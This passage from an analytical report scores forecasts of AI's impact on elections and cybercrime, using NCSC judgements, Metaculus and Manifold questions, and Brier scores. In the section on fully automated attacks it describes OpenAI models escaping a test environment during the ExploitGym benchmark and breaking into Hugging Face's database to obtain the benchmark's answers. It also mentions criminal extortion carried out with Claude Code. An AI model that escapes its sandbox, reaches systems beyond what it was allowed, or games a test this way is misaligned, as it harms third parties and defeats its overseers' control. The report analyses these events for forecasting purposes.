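| Sophisticated uses stay with well-resourced attackers | 0.85 | Probably no | 0.72 | 0.02 |
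| AI contributes to the ransomware threat | 0.65 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Criminal markets sell improved AI-enabled tools | 0.97 | Yes | 0.0009 | 0.94 |
| Gains in malware and movement inside networks stay with capable attackers | 0.85 | Probably no | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The average score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But four of the seven outcomes are doubtful, and the average changes a lot depending on how they are judged.

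| How the doubtful items resolve | Average |
|---|---|
| As in the table | 0.24 |
| Both "stay with" judgements count as correct | 0.04 |
| Both "probably yes" outcomes become no | 0.51 |
| All four doubtful items left out | 0.07 |

The volume judgement is doubtful because nobody can observe a world without AI. AI surely added some attacks, since the hacker who extorted 17 organisations with Claude Code would probably have managed fewer without it. But the NCSC also wrote that defenders' use of AI would offset the impact, and that more work was needed to say by how much. If the judgement was about the net effect, nobody knows whether it was right. The Arup fraud is good evidence for the judgement about social engineering, while phishing's falling share of Mandiant's cases is weak evidence against it.

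The NCSC's two large misses both came from assuming that attackers would need their own training data and expertise. The Claude Code extortionist and the British ransomware seller instead relied on a commercial product. A single Anthropic publication from August 2025 describes both cases. If Anthropic overrated its model's contribution, or if extortion with an off-the-shelf agent doesn't count as sophisticated, the NCSC's average drops from 0.24 to 0.04.

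In the NCSC's partial defence, its uplift table allowed for the ransomware seller, and the agency saw a "realistic possibility", or about 0.45, that data and expertise would matter less over time as better models spread. That hedged forecast proved more accurate than the confident sentence before it.

The two judgements are still wrong under their assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", because a coding agent on general sale in 2025 was well short of such a breakthrough.

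### Fully automated attacks: still open

In May 2025 the NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027. The verdict is *still open*. The forecast period has less than four weeks left if "to 2027" means the start of that year, and more than a year left if it means the end. The forecast will score 0.09 if no such attack happens and 0.49 if one does.

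The closest event was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym with their safety refusals reduced. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other software on OpenAI's systems. They then combined exposed passwords or keys with more unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database, which stored the benchmark's answers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three such flaws across the two companies.

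That was automated, advanced and complete from start to finish, but it had no attacker. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* calls it the best real-world example so far of an end-to-end autonomous attack, but also "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The NCSC's phrase, read literally, might cover it, though the forecast was apparently about criminals and spies.

The other candidates fall short. The criminal system exploit_agent used published flaws, so it was hardly advanced. People stepped in during the Claude espionage campaign of 2025. OpenAI models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, but it was a simulation with no defenders.

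A criminal would only have to repeat what OpenAI's models did by mistake, but for now access limits stand in the way. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, and that freely downloadable models had not reached that level by July. If those limits fail or other developers catch up during 2027, a probability of 0.30 will look too low for the later deadline.

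Some of the NCSC's other 2025 judgements have already come true. It thought AI was highly likely (0.85) to help skilled attackers discover and exploit zero-days. If Google is right about the criminal exploit it reported in May 2026, that judgement scores 0.02. The NCSC also thought the most significant development was highly likely to be in finding and exploiting flaws. By April 2026, The Record was quoting officials who described tests in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, some more than twenty years old.

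The agency has since made a firmer forecast that attackers are likely (about 0.65) to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). Its annual review in November carried a similar warning about AI malware, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). The 2028 forecast specifies a target, a method and a date, but without a number it will be hard to judge whether the attacks happened "at scale".

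### What forecasting websites expected

The clearest probabilities came from Metaculus and from Manifold, a site where users bet play money. Their questions have dates and resolution rules, and most of those about 2024 have resolved.

A crowd's last forecast overstates its accuracy, because on the day before a deadline anyone can see that the event hasn't happened. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole life of a question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for perfect certainty. A probability *p* on the correct answer earns 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*). Solving for *p* gives the constant probability that would have produced the score, which is a fair guide to what the crowd believed while the question was open.

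Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) concerned networks of fake accounts in the 2024 presidential race. Its 65 forecasters ended at 66% for "yes", but the answer was "no" and they scored −83.7. A steady forecast of about 72% for "yes" would have earned the same score, since log₂ *p* = −1.837 gives a probability *p* of about 0.28 for "no".

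Users also forecast whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election, in Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023). Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) was about a damaging deepfake that made front-page news. Metaculus' *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) were about catastrophes that people might blame on AI. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 129 people forecast whether there would be a serious attack that relied on language models.

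| Event | Last forecast | Steady forecast over the question's life | Happened? | Brier score, last | Brier score, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reports AI-driven fake accounts, 2024 race | 66% | 72% | No | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Politician blames a deepfake for a loss, before 2025 | 1% | 65% | No | below 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Damaging deepfake makes a front page in 2023 | 75% | 62% | Yes | 0.06 | 0.15 |
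| AI attack on voting systems, before 2025 | 0.1% | 7% | No | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Major cyberattack using language models, before 2025 | 0.4% | 44% | No | below 0.01 | 0.19 |
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster from an AI attack, before 2025 | 0.5% | 3% | No | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The crowd was right to dismiss the catastrophes but too quick to expect moderate events, such as a politician blaming a deepfake or a serious attack built on a chatbot. Some of that overestimation was new in 2023–2024. In 2018, 81 people on Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* gave only a 20% chance that a deepfake of a US candidate would pass two million views that year, and it didn't happen.

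The rules of the cyberattack question, reproduced in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, required an attack to kill someone, cause $10 million of damage, or stop a hospital, government facility or large company from carrying out basic functions. Arup lost more than $20 million to fraud in January 2024, but the criminals faked faces and voices rather than using a language model to attack a computer, so the question resolved no. A question worded to cover AI fraud would have resolved yes within four months of opening.

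Manifold's traders faced the opposite problem, because hardly any evidence could satisfy the rules in time. *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024* required credible studies of AI changing an election result, confirmed by election authorities or observers, all by 31 December. One trader pointed out that such studies can take months or a year. The market would have favoured "no" even if a fake had swung a vote in November. In another Manifold market, *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, a moderator asked whether anyone knew of a qualifying case and was then inclined to settle on "no" by default.

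Later questions about cyberattacks produced one good forecast and one poor one. The good one came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which opened *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) in December 2025. The question covered critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. Its 67 forecasters ended at 4%, and the event didn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.002. To qualify, an attack needed a state behind it, substantial use of AI and real disruption, all publicly established. Investigators can seldom prove that an intruder used AI, so a low forecast was sensible whatever the true level of danger.

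Forecasters expected AI to gain unauthorized access to systems by itself much later than it did. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), the median date from 14 people was July 2028, with a one-in-four chance of it happening before 30 January 2027. OpenAI's models did it in July 2026.

#### Forecasters who grade themselves

The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and scores them a year later. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) gives its own tally since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if only full hits count. In 2023 the report predicted that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. It later marked the prediction "Partial", with the note "Not yet, but there's still time". Under the rules used here, the verdict would be *not borne out*.

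They also predicted that a deepfake or AI-driven attack would trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security. Their State of AI Report essay, *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, explained that a scheduled debate would not count. In 2026 they acknowledged that no emergency debate triggered by an attack had been established, but still gave themselves another "Partial". They deserve credit for publishing their grades, which almost no executive or minister in the registers did.

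### Who did best?

| Group | Predictions | Borne out | Partly | Not | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology executives and security companies | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Governments and agencies | 22 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Other experts and surveys | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sceptical researchers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Governments have the most successes, but they also made most of the predictions. Their agencies mostly forecast that people would use AI or that old risks would continue, which is easier to get right than predicting surges or collapses. Industry's only success was Kopcienski's prediction that AI would not create malware in 2024. The sceptical researchers have the highest success rate, but they made only four predictions, none with a probability.

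Only 13 of the 36 forecasts have both a probability and an outcome, and British and American agencies made all 13. Their average Brier score is 0.15, or 0.07 without the five whose outcomes are arguable. The lower figure is close to the 0.074 that Mandel and Barnes found for professional intelligence analysts, though the questions here were probably easier. Brier scores can't be used to compare the agencies with the executives or the academics, who gave no probabilities.

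The claim that election forecasters overstated the effects of AI fits the forecasts that made headlines better than the forecasts as a whole. It fits Schmidt, the World Economic Forum and politicians such as Jourová, but not the NCSC, CISA, ODNI or the sceptics. The claim is part of a common reading of these years, which also holds that cyber forecasters got the direction right but understated the speed.

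The accuracy of the cyberattack forecasts depends on when people made them. In 2023 many people, including half of BlackBerry's respondents, expected too much too soon. By 2024 and 2025 forecasters were underestimating the threat. The NCSC expected only well-resourced actors to make sophisticated use of AI, and Metaculus users predicted an AI break-out in 2028. Forecasters may have lowered their expectations because 2024 was quiet, just as the tools were about to improve.

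The two fields also differ partly because election forecasters predicted harm to the vote, while cyber forecasters mostly predicted that AI would help attackers. A cyber forecaster who had predicted that AI would double losses by 2025 would have done about as badly as Schmidt, since complaints mentioning AI accounted for only 4% of the losses reported to the FBI that year.

The evidence for the pattern is thin for both elections and cyberattacks. Three registered election predictions, from Schmidt, Marcus and the World Economic Forum, could be read as claiming harm at scale or beyond. For cyberattacks, the finding that forecasts understated the speed of change rests on two NCSC judgements, both scored against a single Anthropic publication, and on a Metaculus question with 14 forecasters. If the NCSC's May 2025 forecast of automated attacks fails in 2027, that would be stronger evidence than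 all of these, because the agency gave its odds before anyone had reported an AI running most of a break-in.

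## What should forecasters and their readers do differently?

In 2023 and 2024, the best-known election forecasters expected too much harm, while several cyber forecasters expected change too late. Neither more caution nor more alarm would have fixed these forecasts. The remedies mostly concern how people build and word a forecast.

### Forecast each step separately

Eric Schmidt correctly predicted that AI fakes would appear in the 2024 campaigns, but they did not flood the campaigns as he expected. Because he combined the two predictions into one claim, listeners could not tell how confident he was in each. Forecasters would be clearer if they gave separate probabilities for whether AI can do something, whether people will use it that way, whether the use will have a measurable effect, and whether it will disrupt anything.

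Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that, by the end of 2028, criminals will be able to get an AI system that can break into a well-defended company. If they can get it, there is a 50% chance that ransomware gangs will use it regularly. If they use it, there is a 30% chance of a clear rise in losses. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%. If the forecaster mentions only the first step, many readers will treat the other two as certain.

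AI capabilities are often easier to forecast than their consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
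| Software bugs fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking-competition tasks solved (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold, so discounting every forecast for hype would not have corrected both errors. Among the tests, their forecasts were furthest off on hacking. Judging by the few dozen people who explained their answers, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores.

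Evidence from Britain in late 2026 shows why forecasters need to separate the steps. Software companies are finding and fixing flaws at a record rate, but Martin reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. At large organisations, 88% of the incidents the NCSC recorded began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the agency described most of the capability in recent state-backed incidents as "not an advanced, autonomous end-to-end AI attack". The capability now exists, but its effect on the number of attacks is still a forecast.

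### Start from what usually happens

Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", the small share of entrants with the best scores. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites a 2015 finding that their skill persisted, which would not happen if they had just been lucky.

Even skilled people struggle to beat simple rules. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

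The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. The same participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they were not sceptical of all new technology.

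These results suggest starting forecasts of AI capability from the trend, and forecasts of effects on voters from the usual size of such effects, which for campaign contact in general elections is close to zero. A forecaster who did this in 2023 and remembered the deepfake scares of 2018 and 2020 would have expected many fakes and no measurable change in the vote. For cybercrime, the default forecast was that losses would rise, because they had risen every year since 2017, so only an increase well above the earlier rate would have been informative.

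A base rate can go out of date quickly, because use can jump once a tool becomes good enough or respectable enough. Spending on AI-made campaign ads grew more than 3,000-fold between 2024 and 2026, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the 2024 total.

A good record on such questions doesn't show who is right about larger dangers. In the institute's tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. The sceptics' success in forecasting AI's effect on the 2024 elections is similarly weak evidence about other risks from AI.

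### Give the number as well as the word

Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted the phrase "serious possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. If an analyst believes 65% and the reader assumes 20%, the reader's expected Brier score worsens by (0.20 − 0.65)², or about 0.20. A published table that defines such phrases as probabilities prevents most of this loss in accuracy. If an agency believes 80% and writes "highly likely", a reader with the table assumes 85%, which worsens the expected score by only 0.0025.

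The yardstick therefore loses little precision, but it helps only readers who have it, and only if its terms are kept when forecasts are reported. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gave no probability. The agency had dropped a "likely" in the same way in January 2024. A figure such as "about 85%" is harder to leave out, and journalists would probably quote it.

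### Say what would void the forecast, and who will count

Forecasters can give a separate forecast for each scenario of AI progress instead of assuming that no breakthrough will happen, as the NCSC did in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey in which experts estimated the cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median forecast for 2028 is $35 billion. If it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median is $50 billion.

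This is better than a clause that cancels the forecast, because there is still a number to check if progress is fast. But what happens may fall between the two descriptions, and then each forecaster can choose the one that makes their forecast look more accurate.

The source used to settle a question can also change. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI scored asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI removed the category that April, so nobody could score the answers.

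Britain's count of "nationally significant" cyber incidents has a similar problem. Constantin reports that it rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, then fell to 80 the following year. But in April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the rate was holding at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Four a week from October to April would come to more than 100, so the two figures can't both be counts of the same thing. A 2025 forecast of a further rise would have been wrong by this count, possibly without any change in the attacks.

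A usable question therefore includes the definition, a rule that the first published figure counts, and a rule for what happens if no figure is published.

### Ask whether, then ask when

BlackBerry's respondents expected roughly the right event too soon, and Metaculus users expected an AI's first unaided break-in about two years later than it happened. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a study in which experts on biological risk made a much larger error of the same kind. Most did not expect AI to match teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

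Forecasts can also become outdated while people are still making them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, opened on 20 April, that asked for the longest software task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4. On 8 May, with the survey still open, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours.

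Forecasters who expect fast progress make timing errors too. *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The institute's survey on major risks separates the two questions well. It first asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave a 62% chance. It then asked when the event would come, assuming that it happens, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 16% by 2031, though medians don't multiply exactly.

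This format also shows how much a quiet period should reassure readers. If nothing has happened by 2031, the chance of such an event by 2050 falls from 62% to (0.62 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155), or 55%. The drop is small because most of the forecast risk came after 2031. No one can identify an election that AI fakes decided in 2024, which is strong evidence against predictions of a disaster that year but, similarly, much weaker evidence about the risk in 2028.

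### When a warning is worth a false alarm

People who issue warnings can fairly reply to this scoring that a disaster need not be likely to be worth warning about. Suppose, using invented figures, that an election authority could spend £2 million on staff to trace and debunk fakes in the last days of a campaign. This would halve the chance of a fake forcing a rerun, which would cost £100 million. The expected saving is £50 million times the probability of a rerun without the staff, so the spending is worthwhile if that probability is above 4%. At 5%, the warning is worth issuing, although there would be no rerun at least 19 times out of 20.

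Officials who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning, and this calculation leaves out that cost. Suppose a later warning gives a 40% chance of the same harm, so that acting on it is worth 0.4 × £50 million − £2 million, or £18 million. If one false alarm makes officials 20% less likely to act on that warning, the false alarm costs an average of £3.6 million. Including that cost whenever no rerun happens raises the break-even probability from 4% to about 10%, so the 5% warning is no longer worth acting on.

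How much trust a forecaster loses after a false alarm must depend on how the warning was worded. An authority that said "one chance in twenty" was not wrong if nothing happened, and can give the same warning next time. Someone who said the elections "are going to be a mess" can't defend himself that way, because he never gave a low probability.

Forecasts can also harm the public. Ternovski and colleagues found that warnings about deepfakes made people disbelieve real videos. Preparing for the wrong danger also uses up money and attention. The 2024 cyber forecasts emphasized phishing most, but over the next two years a growing share of intruders got in through software flaws.

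The other defence is that the warning prevented the harm. Readers can check this more easily if the forecaster says in advance what evidence prevention would leave, such as blocked calls or seized tools.

### Did the forecasters change their minds?

The World Economic Forum's respondents barely changed their assessment. In January 2025, the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* again ranked misinformation first among risks over two years and commented that concern had "remained high following a year of 'super elections'". The *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked it second, behind the use of trade and sanctions as weapons, which had climbed eight places. The lower rank doesn't show that respondents worried less about misinformation, because their concern about the other risk may have grown more. Adverse outcomes of AI, listed separately, ranked 29th, 31st and 30th in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports.

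The 2024 and 2026 percentages aren't directly comparable as measures of concern, because each respondent could pick five risks in 2024 but named one in 2026. In the 2024 edition, 53% picked AI-generated misinformation as likely to cause a crisis that year, and in 2026, 7% picked misinformation.

The NCSC's probability terms make its revisions easier to see. It called a rise in the volume and impact of attacks "almost certain" in 2024 and "highly likely" in 2025. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC's view of timing changed much more. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The NCSC's forecast for 2028 is bolder than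 its earlier ones, but "AI-powered malware" still needs a definition, because the term might cover ransomware that a criminal debugged with a chatbot.

The US government disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, one of the bodies best placed to update the 2024 warnings, well before the 2026 midterms.

### Two warnings rewritten for 2028

Schmidt's warning and one of Europol's from 2023 can both be turned into questions that somebody could settle.

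| | Election question | Cyber question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Schmidt: the campaign will be full of false information that anyone can generate | Europol: criminals can commit online fraud at "significantly increased scale" |
| Event | AI-made items are at least 25% of viral falsehoods about the US presidential race | Reported losses from internet crime exceed $40 billion in 2028 |
| Source | The News Literacy Project's final tally, using its own labels | The FBI's annual internet crime report, first published total |
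| Date | Items that spread by election day, 7 November 2028 | Calendar year 2028 |
| Void if | No tally of at least 300 items by July 2029 | No report by the end of 2029 |
| Starting probability | 40% | 50% |

In 2024, 6% of items were AI-made. If that share doubled every two years, which is a guess, it would reach 24% in 2028, just under the threshold, and the odds would be about even. Better tools and bolder campaigns could push the share up faster. But the most common falsehood in 2024 was a bare claim, which needs no AI, and fact-checkers can't tell when a chatbot wrote one. The reasons to expect a lower share seem slightly stronger, so the forecast is 40%. If the same project's collection for the 2026 midterms is still near 6% AI-made, the forecast should drop below 20%.

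Forecasts of disruption should be much lower. IPIE's researchers covered 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and no AI-made fake is known to have halted or overturned the vote in any of them. A standard rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record, which gives a probability of 1 in 52, or about 2%, for any one national election. Better AI tools might justify doubling that.

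For the cyber question, the 2025 total of $20.9 billion would reach about $31 billion in 2028 if it rose by $3.5 billion a year, the recent average, or about $43 billion if it grew by 27% a year, also the recent average. The experts' medians of $35 billion and $50 billion fall on either side of the $40 billion threshold. If the chance of passing that threshold is 35% with slow AI progress and 70% with rapid progress, and the two are equally likely, the overall chance is about 52%.

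A "yes" would not prove that AI was responsible. The $15 billion gap between the experts' two medians is the closest thing to a written estimate of AI's contribution, but a world with rapid AI progress would also differ in other ways that affect fraud, such as the price of cryptocurrency.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question of this type in 2022, settled by the FBI's report for that year. Its 35 forecasters gave a final probability of 81% to "yes", the correct answer, and earned a Brier score of 0.04. The FBI's total for 2026, due in spring 2027, should be the first evidence on the 2028 question. The experts' median forecasts for 2026 are $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, so a total near the higher figure would justify raising the 50% forecast to about 65%.
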